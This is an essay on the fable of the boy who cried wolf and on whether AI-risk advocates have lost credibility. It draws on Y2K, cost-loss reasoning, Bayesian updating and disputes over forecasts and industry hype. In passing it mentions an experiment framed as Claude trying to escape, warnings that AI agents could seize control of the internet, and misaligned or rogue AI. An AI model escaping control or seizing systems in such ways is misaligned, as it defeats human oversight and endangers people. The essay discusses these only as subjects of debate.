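# The boy who cried wolf and warnings about AI risk

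## The fable and what it means to cry wolf

"The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is a fable traditionally credited to Aesop, a storyteller in ancient Greece, and is the source of the English phrase "to cry wolf." People now often cite it when arguing about those who publicly warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe or human extinction. Some critics say these advocates have raised the alarm too often to be believed, while some defenders answer that the wolf does come in the story.

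In the Library of Congress' *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a boy minding his master's sheep grows bored. His master has told him to call for help if a wolf attacks. He has seen nothing that even looks like a wolf, but he runs toward the village shouting "Wolf! Wolf!" The villagers drop their work and hurry to the pasture, where they find him laughing. A few days later he does it again. Then one evening a real wolf attacks. The boy shouts in terror, but nobody comes, and the wolf kills many of the sheep. The Greek text ends with the moral that liars' reward is to be disbelieved even when they tell the truth.

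The tale is number 210 in the Perry Index, the standard catalogue of Aesop's fables. It existed only in Greek until the fifteenth century, when it was translated into Latin and the German doctor and humanist Heinrich Steinhöwel included it in a collection that spread it across Europe. William Caxton, who brought printing to England, translated his Aesop from French. He finished printing it on 26 March 1484, according to the closing note transcribed in the Gesamtkatalog der Wiegendrucke, a catalogue of fifteenth-century printed books. Caxton kept the Greek moral that people do not readily believe a known liar. In 1692, Roger L'Estrange called the story "A Boy and False Alarms" and took it mainly as a lesson about when joking is out of place.

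The English writer Samuel Croxall, whose collection dates from 1722, applied the fable to politics. He too began with the liar, but then complained of alarms over "imaginary dangers in respect of the public", which go on until the cry "grows quite stale and threadbare" and people no longer know when to guard against real ones. This second complaint doesn't require a liar, because a person can honestly believe in an imaginary danger and a repeated cry goes stale either way. Modern dictionaries include both senses. Brewer's defines crying wolf as giving a false alarm, with no mention of intent, while Oxford's definition is about false claims that lead people to disbelieve later true ones.

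### Five acts with one name

In current use the phrase covers at least five acts, and they deserve different responses.

The boy lies when he says there is a wolf, because he knows there isn't one. A sincere false alarm is a mistake. On 13 January 2018, for example, people in Hawaii received an official alert of an incoming ballistic missile. No missile was coming, but the state had not meant to deceive anyone.

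Someone who gives a low-probability warning thinks the event is unlikely but bad enough to act on, and may have made no mistake even if it never happens. BusinessGreen's *The real message from the parable of the boy who cried wolf* retells the fable with an honest and conscientious boy. On his first night alone, he hears wolves howling beyond the ridge. He knows that they usually keep away from the village, but also that the winter has left them starving and that the fence is weak, so he rings the bell. No wolf attacks that night, and the villagers tell him not to mess them around again, even though his reasoning was sound when he rang.

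Sometimes a warning fails to come true because people acted on it. If the wolf hears the villagers running up the hill and slinks off before they arrive, they find the sheep grazing quietly, just as they would if the boy had lied.

The remaining act is to call for precautions without predicting anything. A fire inspector who orders sprinklers for a school is not forecasting a fire, so thirty years without one would not prove the inspector wrong. Someone could still object that the sprinklers were a waste of money.

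Of the five acts, the Greek moral covers only the lie. The villagers know the boy meant to deceive them because he laughs at them. Without the laughter, one could argue that the story also covers honest mistakes, since the villagers stop coming after twice finding no wolf, and they would also have found no wolf if he had been mistaken. Most audiences for a failed warning get no such evidence of intent, and have to work out which of the five acts they have witnessed.

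### Y2K, the hard case

The averted danger is the hardest of these to recognise. The best-known candidate is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so software that sorted or subtracted dates could mistake 2000 for 1900.

The Y2K faults were real. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), a lecture by Martyn Thomas, the engineer who had led Deloitte's international Y2K work, collects cases from before the deadline. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999 as a test, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates in some way. About 4% of those 83, or roughly three, had trouble with the year 2000. That is a tiny share, but Kraft counted every controller as critical because it could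 not sell food from a production line it could not monitor.

After the date passed, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted hundreds of reported computer problems but no serious disruption in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). It estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion on the problem and judged the spending necessary.

Repairs explain some of this quiet, but there are two reasons to doubt that they explain all of it. The first comes from the Senate committee's own figures. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment) to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, two to three thousand times lower. It is hard to see how repairs could account for a gap that size, so the earlier estimate was probably wrong.

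The other reason is that those who did little to prepare had less trouble than expected. In September 1999, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* that the same Senate committee was worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations. Afterwards the committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". The economist John Quiggin emphasises this in *Y2K*, a look back after twenty-five years. He belonged to a small group of sceptics who thought that most organisations could fix date errors as they appeared, and who predicted a non-event even for the schools, small businesses and countries that had barely prepared. He accepted, however, that critical systems dependent on exact dates needed repair in advance.

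The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* defends the repairs. It concedes that South Korea and Russia did little, but argues that software patches went out worldwide, so others' work protected the unprepared. The Senate committee added that many countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed, partly by copying what others had learned. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, also told the Senate that the press had underreported trouble overseas because people were embarrassed to talk about it, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

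These answers are partly convincing. Patches are a good explanation for offices that ran standard commercial software, but a much weaker one for custom systems that nobody abroad could patch. If a country that started its repairs late could catch up in two months, its danger was real but cheaper to remove than the warnings had implied.

Y2K repairs probably explain most of the calm in large organisations whose work depended on dates, and much less of it elsewhere. Nobody can reliably measure either share. The National Academies, in a case study of the US Air Force's preparations, noted that "surprisingly little analysis" took place after 1 January 2000, and Quiggin says much the same. The main witnesses were not neutral either. Thomas had run Y2K projects for a living, the committee had spent two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would go wrong.

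Y2K was therefore partly an averted danger and partly a sincere false alarm, so it isn't a clear-cut precedent. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the episode as a rehearsal for preventing dangerous AI. It describes the two usual accounts of Y2K, that the investment saved everyone or that there was never much to fear.

### Who lost the sheep?

The traditional reading blames the boy, because he lied. The Greek moral and Caxton both read the fable this way, and the text supports them, since the boy had a working alarm and ruined it for fun. But the ending is odd for a story about just deserts. In most versions the boy survives and the sheep die, and the sheep belong to his master. Some later poets seem to have noticed the problem. In John Hookham Frere's version of 1830, the wolf eats the boy as well.

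One can also blame the villagers for no longer checking. The two hoaxes gave them reason to distrust the boy but no reason to think wolves were less of a threat. The forest was as close as before and the flock was worth as much. One person could have walked up the hill to look. In the villagers' defence, they had lost all or part of a day's work to each false alarm, and a cry from a known joker was almost no evidence of a wolf. The charge is much stronger in the BusinessGreen version, where the villagers do come and then explain away what they find. The boy shows them a broken fence and blood on the grass. Most of them count 99 sheep where there should be 100, but two men count 100 and another insists on 101, so the head shepherd declares the data inconclusive. He adds that one sheep costs less than a better fence.

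A third reading is that the village as a whole was at fault, because it relied on one bored boy to guard its flock. He had nobody to relieve him, and the villagers had no second source to check his reports against. Even after they decided his word was worthless, they left him in charge of the alarm, when they could have replaced him after the first hoax or sent an adult to sit with him. This reading doesn't excuse the boy, but it identifies the mistake that would have been easiest to correct, and it is the only one of the three that would still apply if he had been honest but short-sighted.

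*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a very short fable that the law professor James Grimmelmann posted on his blog in May 2022, puts the blame entirely on the villagers. They narrate it, and they keep mentioning what good villagers they are. The first time they come running, they find no wolf. When the boy insists that he saw one, they call him a liar, because they say everyone knows there are no wolves around here. The second time, they see the wolf themselves at the far end of the clearing. They now say everyone knows the local wolves are scared of people, so the boy was lying when he said it had been close. The third time, the wolf is strolling near them. They say everyone knows wolves are friendly, so he was lying when he said it had eaten a sheep. At the fourth cry, they stay at work. The next day they find the sheep gone and the boy dead, and they agree that it was all his fault.

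Grimmelmann's fable never mentions AI, and he filed it under culture and politics. It adds to the older story by showing how an audience can make true warnings count as false alarms. The wolf is there all along, but the villagers decide what counts as a wolf only after looking at the evidence, and each time they require slightly more than they have seen. By the end they hold three inconsistent beliefs (there are no wolves, the wolves are timid, the wolves are friendly), and they have used each one to accuse the boy of lying.

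The satire works because its author decides whether there is a wolf. A real audience does not know whether there is one, and a person giving warnings can change what counts as evidence just as easily, by treating every rustle in the bushes as confirmation. The boy and the villagers would have been better off agreeing beforehand on what they would accept as a wolf.

### Tired listeners and distrustful ones

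People often confuse alarm fatigue with the cry-wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is a dulled response to alarms after exposure to many, most of them false or unimportant. In the cry-wolf effect, people trust later warnings less, or act on them less, because earlier alarms were false.

Fatigue sets in when people hear so many alarms that they stop paying attention. A nurse on a ward full of beeping monitors may stop noticing the beeps because so few of them matter, even while believing that every one is accurate. The cry-wolf effect depends on the alarms having been false, and it can begin after only one or two. The villagers in the fable have stopped trusting the boy, but they are not tired of alarms, since they have heard only two in several days. Croxall's stale and threadbare cry is closer to fatigue.

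Real cases can mix alarm fatigue with lost trust. False fire alarms were so common at Boland Hall, a dormitory at Seton Hall University in New Jersey, that many students had learned to ignore them. When a fire broke out there in January 2000, three students died and more than fifty people were injured. Some who stayed in bed may have judged the alarm false, and others may hardly have noticed it. Sounding fewer trivial alarms would help with fatigue, even if those alarms were all accurate, but rebuilding trust would take something like a better record or an honest account of why the last alarm was wrong.

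### Why lying and being wrong are different charges

Someone who says that an AI-risk advocate has cried wolf may mean that the advocate lied or that the advocate was mistaken, and the two charges need different evidence. To prove a lie, a critic has to show that the advocate did not believe the warning, for example with private remarks that contradict it. A motive such as money or attention is a reason to look for a lie but does not prove one, because people with something to gain can also be sincere. Motives are irrelevant to whether the advocate was mistaken. To judge that, the critic needs to know what the advocate predicted, how likely the advocate said it was, the date by which it was supposed to happen, and whether that date has passed.

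Once the villagers knew that the boy's shout had no connection to wolves, they could reasonably ignore it. A watchman who sometimes mistakes dogs for wolves is still looking at the forest, so ignoring him would mean losing real information. His mistakes are a reason to trust him less, and how much less depends on how often he errs and how many wolves he has caught. He can also describe what he saw, so others can judge it for themselves.

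The boy in the fable lies, so the story doesn't show how to treat a watchman who is honestly mistaken. To apply it unchanged to AI-risk advocates, a critic would have to show that they are lying. A critic who thinks they are honest but wrong has to argue from their record instead.

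## The charge that AI-risk warnings have spent their credibility

At the 2024 DealBook Summit, an annual business conference in New York, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a panel of AI experts that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, said people had once thought that trains and electricity would end the world too, so the present fear was typical.

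Roose said only that listeners were losing faith. A critic who thinks they are right to lose it needs a longer argument:

1. AI-risk advocates predicted catastrophe from particular models or by particular dates.
2. The catastrophe did not come.
3. Their later warnings therefore deserve less belief.
4. So they should have waited until the danger was clearer, or the public should ignore them now.

Guo's version relies on predictions that other people made about other technologies, and the history doesn't support it. An essayist sympathetic to the advocates checked in January 2025 and found nobody who had expected trains or electricity to end the world. Victorian doctors did speculate that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain and drove passengers mad. That shows experts can be wrong about a new technology, but those doctors were not predicting extinction.

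The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop its completion, saying it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, replied that leading physicists agreed there was no danger. AI researchers have no such consensus, and some of the most cited among them are giving the warnings.

### The search for failed predictions

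Roose's charge requires a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that has proved false, and the same essayist went looking for one. Five public versions of the accusation, including Roose's, cited none. The essayist then asked for examples on Twitter. No reply contained such a prediction, but several pointed to episodes that had plausibly lost the advocates some trust.

One example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI held back in 2019 and that people remember as "too dangerous" to release. OpenAI was worried about misinformation and other small-scale misuse and postponed the release while it studied them, so at worst it raised a false alarm about those risks.

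Critics also cite three documents from 2023: the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models, the short statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and an article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of them gave a date for catastrophe or said that existing models were an immediate danger. But the open letter called for the pause to begin immediately, and a reader could easily have mistaken that urgency for a prediction that catastrophe was near.

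Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show him wrong before 2043. That is a good answer to people who already accuse him of crying wolf, but it also means the forecast does little to build a track record in the meantime.

The most awkward example was a 2023 proposal for regulation from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. It said that models trained using between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that their goals differed badly from what people intended. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A machine doing a million billion of them every second would take about three years to reach 10^23. The Future Society wanted developers to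 accept outside audits, and to pause or even withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". But by one estimate Meta's Llama 2-70B was already over the lower limit, and Meta had let anyone download it that summer.

The essayist called that limit a mistake but not a failed prediction, because proposing a rule is different from forecasting a disaster. This is only partly convincing, because saying that a model could threaten human existence is a claim about the model, and years of harmless use are evidence against that claim. One commenter added that most of the thresholds critics complain about would have triggered measures such as liability rules rather than bans.

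The clearest false alarm came from StopAI, a civil-resistance group. According to one reply, StopAI claimed that every model above 10^23 FLOP risked sudden human extinction, demanded that developers delete them, and later removed the claim from its website. The essayist couldn't verify this but found it believable and asked critics not to judge the whole movement by its fringe.

Yudkowsky is harder to assess. He thinks that at any point an AI could improve itself into something that overpowers humanity, and he has repeatedly refused to say when. If that could happen without warning, his refusal is honest, but it also means that no number of years without a catastrophe would count against him.

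Yudkowsky used to be less careful. Garfinkel (2022) reports in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that until at least 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he guessed that his own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Even so, the 1999 forecast was a prediction of extinction with a date attached, and it failed. The Twitter search missed it, perhaps because the predicted cause was nanotechnology rather than AI.

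The search was also limited because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the essayist's followers tended to side with the advocates. The result is decent evidence that critics seldom have a failed prediction in mind when they make the accusation, but weak evidence that no failed prediction exists.

It also could not detect alarm spread without a prediction. In the comments under the essay, readers argued about a popular social-media account's post on an experiment with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One of the researchers complained that the post implied they had caught the model trying to escape in the real world. Another commenter replied that the post quoted the researcher almost word for word and never claimed the escape attempt was real. A third compared the post to drugging a man until he attacks someone, then telling people only that he is dangerous. If the third commenter is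 right, a post can mislead without containing a false sentence, and followers who later learn the missing context may trust the next warning less.

Some supposed alarms are only requests to keep watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, parodied people who confuse the two with a speaker who sees no wolves, asks why anyone would want a boy to watch the sheep and shout if a wolf came, and concludes, "Stop crying wolf." The parody applies well to criticism of proposals for testing and reporting, which may cost too much but cannot turn out to be false. It applies less well to criticism of The Future Society's proposal, which would have withdrawn models as well as monitoring them.

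### What was supposed to have happened by now?

People disagree about whether anyone predicted that AI would have ended the world by now. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long criticized claims that human-level AI is near. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he quotes the writer Casey Mock and endorses his view that the advocates' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception", because the future they imagine keeps failing to arrive. Marcus fears a boy-who-cried-wolf situation when human-level AI does come.

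Many of the best-known forecasts have not yet reached their dates. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reassesses two warnings from that year: the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. El Louadi reads both as predicting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. If that reading is right, neither forecast can fail before 2035.

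The reading also overstates what the scenario predicted. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented one of many possible futures and wrote two endings for it. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Still, they put the year in the title, so it is understandable that readers remember it.

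The essayist also accepted a deadline, conceding that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most. By that test, the charge was premature in January 2025 but could become fair by 2035.

### Whose warnings deserve less belief?

How far a missed warning should lower trust depends partly on who gave it and partly on how likely they said the event was, which the next section covers. Garfinkel argues that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, because Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risk is at best fairly mixed and he tends to be overconfident. That is a good reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's estimate, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to Hinton's or ignoring the argument behind either.

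Advocates sometimes say, reasonably, that a broad coalition cannot keep a perfect record, but they also like to cite its size. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, and anyone who presents those signatures as evidence of danger should expect to share some of the embarrassment if the danger proves exaggerated.

### Too much success, too soon

In June 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches existential risk at Cambridge and shared the advocates' concern, made the most careful case for holding back. He argued that the advocates' publicity might have worked too well, too early. He thought that AI capable of threatening human existence was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty.

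He then imagined a 2028 in which people have had five years of useful AI products and some real harms, but nothing near a catastrophe. The fuss of 2023 looks a bit silly, and politicians who staked their reputations on it are embarrassed. Yet the most dangerous period is only beginning, and advocates have to persuade people who remember how foolish everyone looked last time.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought early awareness might prove necessary even decades in advance, so he did not conclude that the advocates should have kept quiet. He wanted them to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade, and to explain why the work had to start anyway. He also told them not to gloat about winning the public debate, which they might lose again within five years. He urged them not to antagonise researchers who work on AI's present harms, because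 by 2028 those researchers would probably look like the ones who had been right.

One reader replied that even if transformative AI were decades away, AI in 2033 would still be impressive, so few people would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader instead expected people to enjoy impressive products, see no disaster, and decide that the advocates had slowed down something wonderful for nothing.

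When the 2025 essayist also advised stressing uncertainty, a commenter objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. The commenter put the chance of doom at about 90% and was willing to look foolish in the other 10% of cases.

The lull came sooner than Ó hÉigeartaigh had imagined. The introduction to a March 2026 podcast, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, described people who had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Six months later, news outlets were covering the risk of extinction again.

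Forecasts swung just as much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December update from the group behind *AI 2027*, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At that point a critic could fairly say the scenario had been too fast.

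Then METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

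This weakens the case for having waited. If the new forecast is roughly right, the warnings of 2023 came about four years before the critical period, which is little time to write laws and build institutions. Reassurances have also held up poorly. In the summer of 2025, Marcus saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists, except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding.

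But the update is still a forecast, and it predicts capability rather than catastrophe. The group published it in a hurry and warned of possible errors, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on it. The group moved its dates back by years and then forward again within twelve months, which shows that it responds to evidence but also that no one should rely much on the exact date. If 2028 is uneventful, Ó hÉigeartaigh's problem will be worse than he described, because the advocates will have named the year.

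### Are the warnings advertising?

The criticisms so far concern honest mistakes, but other critics say that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to sell their power. These critics had many new statements to point to in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

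Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that he thought swarming AI agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders talk of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. He complains that Coxon and Hubinger gave no evidence and that journalists repeated their round numbers without asking for any. He also lists failed promises from the technology industry, such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two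 years. These failures are a reason to distrust the industry's forecasts generally, but they were sales promises made by other people. Jones himself thinks that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he objects that hype makes such risks harder to believe.

A sincere warning can also work as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says that talk of doom helps sell AI, "intentional or not". He points out that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the 2023 pause letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. But the investment would probably have come anyway, because investors could see what the products did. Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If companies thought talk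 of extinction sold their products, their commercials would probably mention it.

Other sellers have not used the tactic much either. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that fears of an AI overlord were overhyped, and in 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about AI's astounding benefits. Thomas Edison frightened the public about alternating current in the 1880s and 1890s, but that was his competitor's system. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) concedes that the nuclear industry always played down its dangers, and treats the AI companies' approach as radically new.

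He thinks the warnings are really aimed at politicians. In his account, talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from discrimination and deepfakes while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and it let companies present themselves as the only ones able to control the technology. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 observed one. Swaying politicians is a more plausible motive than selling chatbots, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and an executive who sincerely wants everyone to stop may still refuse to stop alone.

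Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth. He says technology companies spent years cultivating the idea of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and interviewers now defer to them even on questions outside their expertise. Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) also accepts that at least some insiders are sincere. Marcus disputes their conclusion because he has never seen a convincing account of how a superintelligent machine would kill every human, and he blames a decade of such talk for making the companies richer and more powerful.

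None of this settles whether the warnings are true. Industry insiders may have a commercial motive for warning about AI, but they also work closely with the technology. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* harshly criticizes the insiders' probabilities, arguing that nobody has any basis for calculating them. Yet it also warns that people who already distrust the industry are too quick to conclude that "they're just trying to scare us."

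To prove deceit, critics would need evidence such as private remarks that contradict the public warnings. Coxon reports that many executives and senior researchers instead tone down their language for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. His is only one account, but internal messages could confirm or refute it.

What the speakers give up also matters. Coxon left his job, whereas Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone. Tone is a poorer guide to sincerity. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, finds it strange that people who think an apocalypse is possible discuss it in careful, clinical language. He still takes them to be sincere, and suggests that they have trained themselves to stay calm.

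Outsiders can't check whether a sincere warning is correct without evidence that the company does not control. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an essay on a personal website, criticises AI labs for announcing alarming behaviour while keeping control of the data, the timing and the interpretation, so the public gets "a warning, but not a neutral test". If independent researchers could repeat the labs' experiments, the speaker's motives would matter much less.

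Amodei's warning could be tested in this way because it expires in September 2027, but he made it conditional on safeguards. If the internet is still under human control then, he could say the safeguards worked, and his critics could say the danger was never real, much as people still argue about Y2K. To avoid that dispute, he would have to say beforehand which safeguards he considers sufficient, and outsiders would have to check whether companies adopted them.

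## The defence that a warning can be right when no wolf appears

Defenders of AI-risk warnings argue that a warning can be right even if no disaster follows. Critics assume otherwise when they count the years without a disaster against AI-risk advocates. The defenders reason that a serious danger is worth guarding against long before it becomes likely, so even an excellent watchman will raise many alarms about disasters that never happen. *Small chance of disaster*, an essay on climate change, gives the example of a fire extinguisher. Your house probably won't catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that you may be right to buy an extinguisher anyway.

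### When should the boy shout?

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a warning is worth issuing, and Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to the fable. Call the cost of running up the hill C, the loss if a wolf reaches an undefended flock L, and the probability that a wolf is there p. If the boy shouts and the villagers come, they pay C whether or not they find a wolf. If he keeps quiet, they lose L with probability p, which averages out at pL. Shouting is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

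p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. Roulston and Smith put the cost at $60 (six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

If the boy judges the odds well and shouts 100 times, always when the chance of a wolf is just above 10%, about 10 shouts will be followed by a wolf and about 90 will be false alarms. The villagers spend $6,000 on running up the hill and save about $6,000 worth of sheep, so they break even. That makes 90% the highest false alarm ratio they should accept. In practice the ratio would be lower, because some shouts would come when a wolf was much more likely. If the boy's estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 100% and he shouted only when they were above 10%, 45% of his warnings would be false.

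The villagers in the fable gave up after two false alarms in three cries, a false-alarm rate of 67%. Roulston and Smith joke that the villagers had evidently not done a cost-benefit analysis. The joke is a little unfair, because the rule only works if the boy shouts when he thinks a wolf is likely enough, and this boy was shouting for fun.

The worse the loss, the more false alarms are worth putting up with. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip, the boy should shout even when the chance of a wolf is only 1%. At that chance, the villagers break even, with 99 false alarms for every real wolf.

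Human extinction would be so much worse than almost any precaution that the ratio falls close to zero. The rule then seems to justify burdensome precautions against any story of extinction, however far-fetched, which should make people suspicious. The rule also takes p as given, but small probabilities are very hard to estimate, and a boy who says 1% may be unable to tell it from 0.001%. Finally, it assumes that the villagers always save the sheep if they come. A long pause in AI development could delay useful medicines and still fail if some developers ignored it. So a low probability is no excuse for ignoring a warning, but the advocates still have to show that their estimate has some basis and that their precaution would work.

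### A 5% chance of wolf

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022), the boy honestly warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. On the first day, the villagers find nothing and call him an alarmist. On the second day, he hears rustling in the bushes and gives the same warning, but only some of them come. On the third day, none of the villagers come, and the wolf eats them all.

The villagers treated a 5% chance of a wolf as a prediction that one would come. If the boy's number is right and each day is independent, the chance of seeing no wolf after three warnings is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%. After 20 warnings it is still 36%. It falls below 5% only after 59 warnings, and by then the villagers could fairly suspect his number.

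That doesn't quite prove they should have come. In Roulston and Smith's village, where the threshold is 10%, people would have been right to stay at work, but Woods's villagers had more to lose because their wolf ate people.

Woods applies the lesson to pandemics, and says that H1N1 influenza and SARS set off alarms but never became global pandemics. This is wrong about H1N1, which the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June 2009. In the fable's terms a wolf did appear, though it was smaller than many people had feared. SARS is a better example, but isolation and quarantine helped to stop it, so it is partly a case of averted danger.

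In the first version of the parable, the boy's estimate rose with each cry. A reader worried that people would conclude they could relax until the odds reached 15% or so, and Woods changed every warning to 5%. The change makes the parable clearer but removes the rising estimate, which is important in arguments about AI.

### Drug doses and elections

Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) is about dangers that grow. Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against exceeding 100 mg, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient takes more and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

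Any drug is toxic at some dose. The doctor didn't know which dose, and never predicted that 250 mg would kill. Alexander thinks some opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, reasoned like the patient. They said advocates had panicked about models trained with 10^23 FLOP, then 10^24, and now 10^25, although the earlier models had turned out to be safe. He replies that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. Nobody knows when that will happen, so he thinks it makes sense to check at each new level of compute, even if the first few checks find nothing.

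He contrasts the doctor with a character called Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators. The risk does not rise with each election, so her tenth warning deserves no more attention than her first, and much less if she sounded very sure of the earlier ones.

You can work out how much less by Bayesian updating, which means changing your belief in each theory according to how probable it made what you then saw. Alexander's example is Western weapons for Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. Suppose you start at even odds and three deliveries pass without a nuclear strike. That had a 94% chance of happening on the first theory and a 100% chance on the second, so your belief in the first should fall from 50% to 0.94 / (0.94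 + 1), or 48.5%.

A confident forecaster loses much more credibility when the predicted event doesn't happen. Suppose Penny puts the chance of dictatorship at 90% per term, you put it at almost zero, and you think each of you is equally likely to be right. Your combined estimate is 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to 0.09%.

The same sum works for other forecasters. Each row starts at even odds between the forecaster and a rival who thinks there is no danger:

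| Chance given in each warning | Belief in the forecaster after 1 miss | After 3 misses | After 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 46.2% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade belongs near the top of this table. If the figure is exactly 10%, someone who initially thought Hubinger and a rival who saw no danger were equally likely to be right should still give Hubinger a 47% chance of being right after a safe decade. One quiet year is therefore no reason to mock him, although his forecast is even harder to test than Hinton's.

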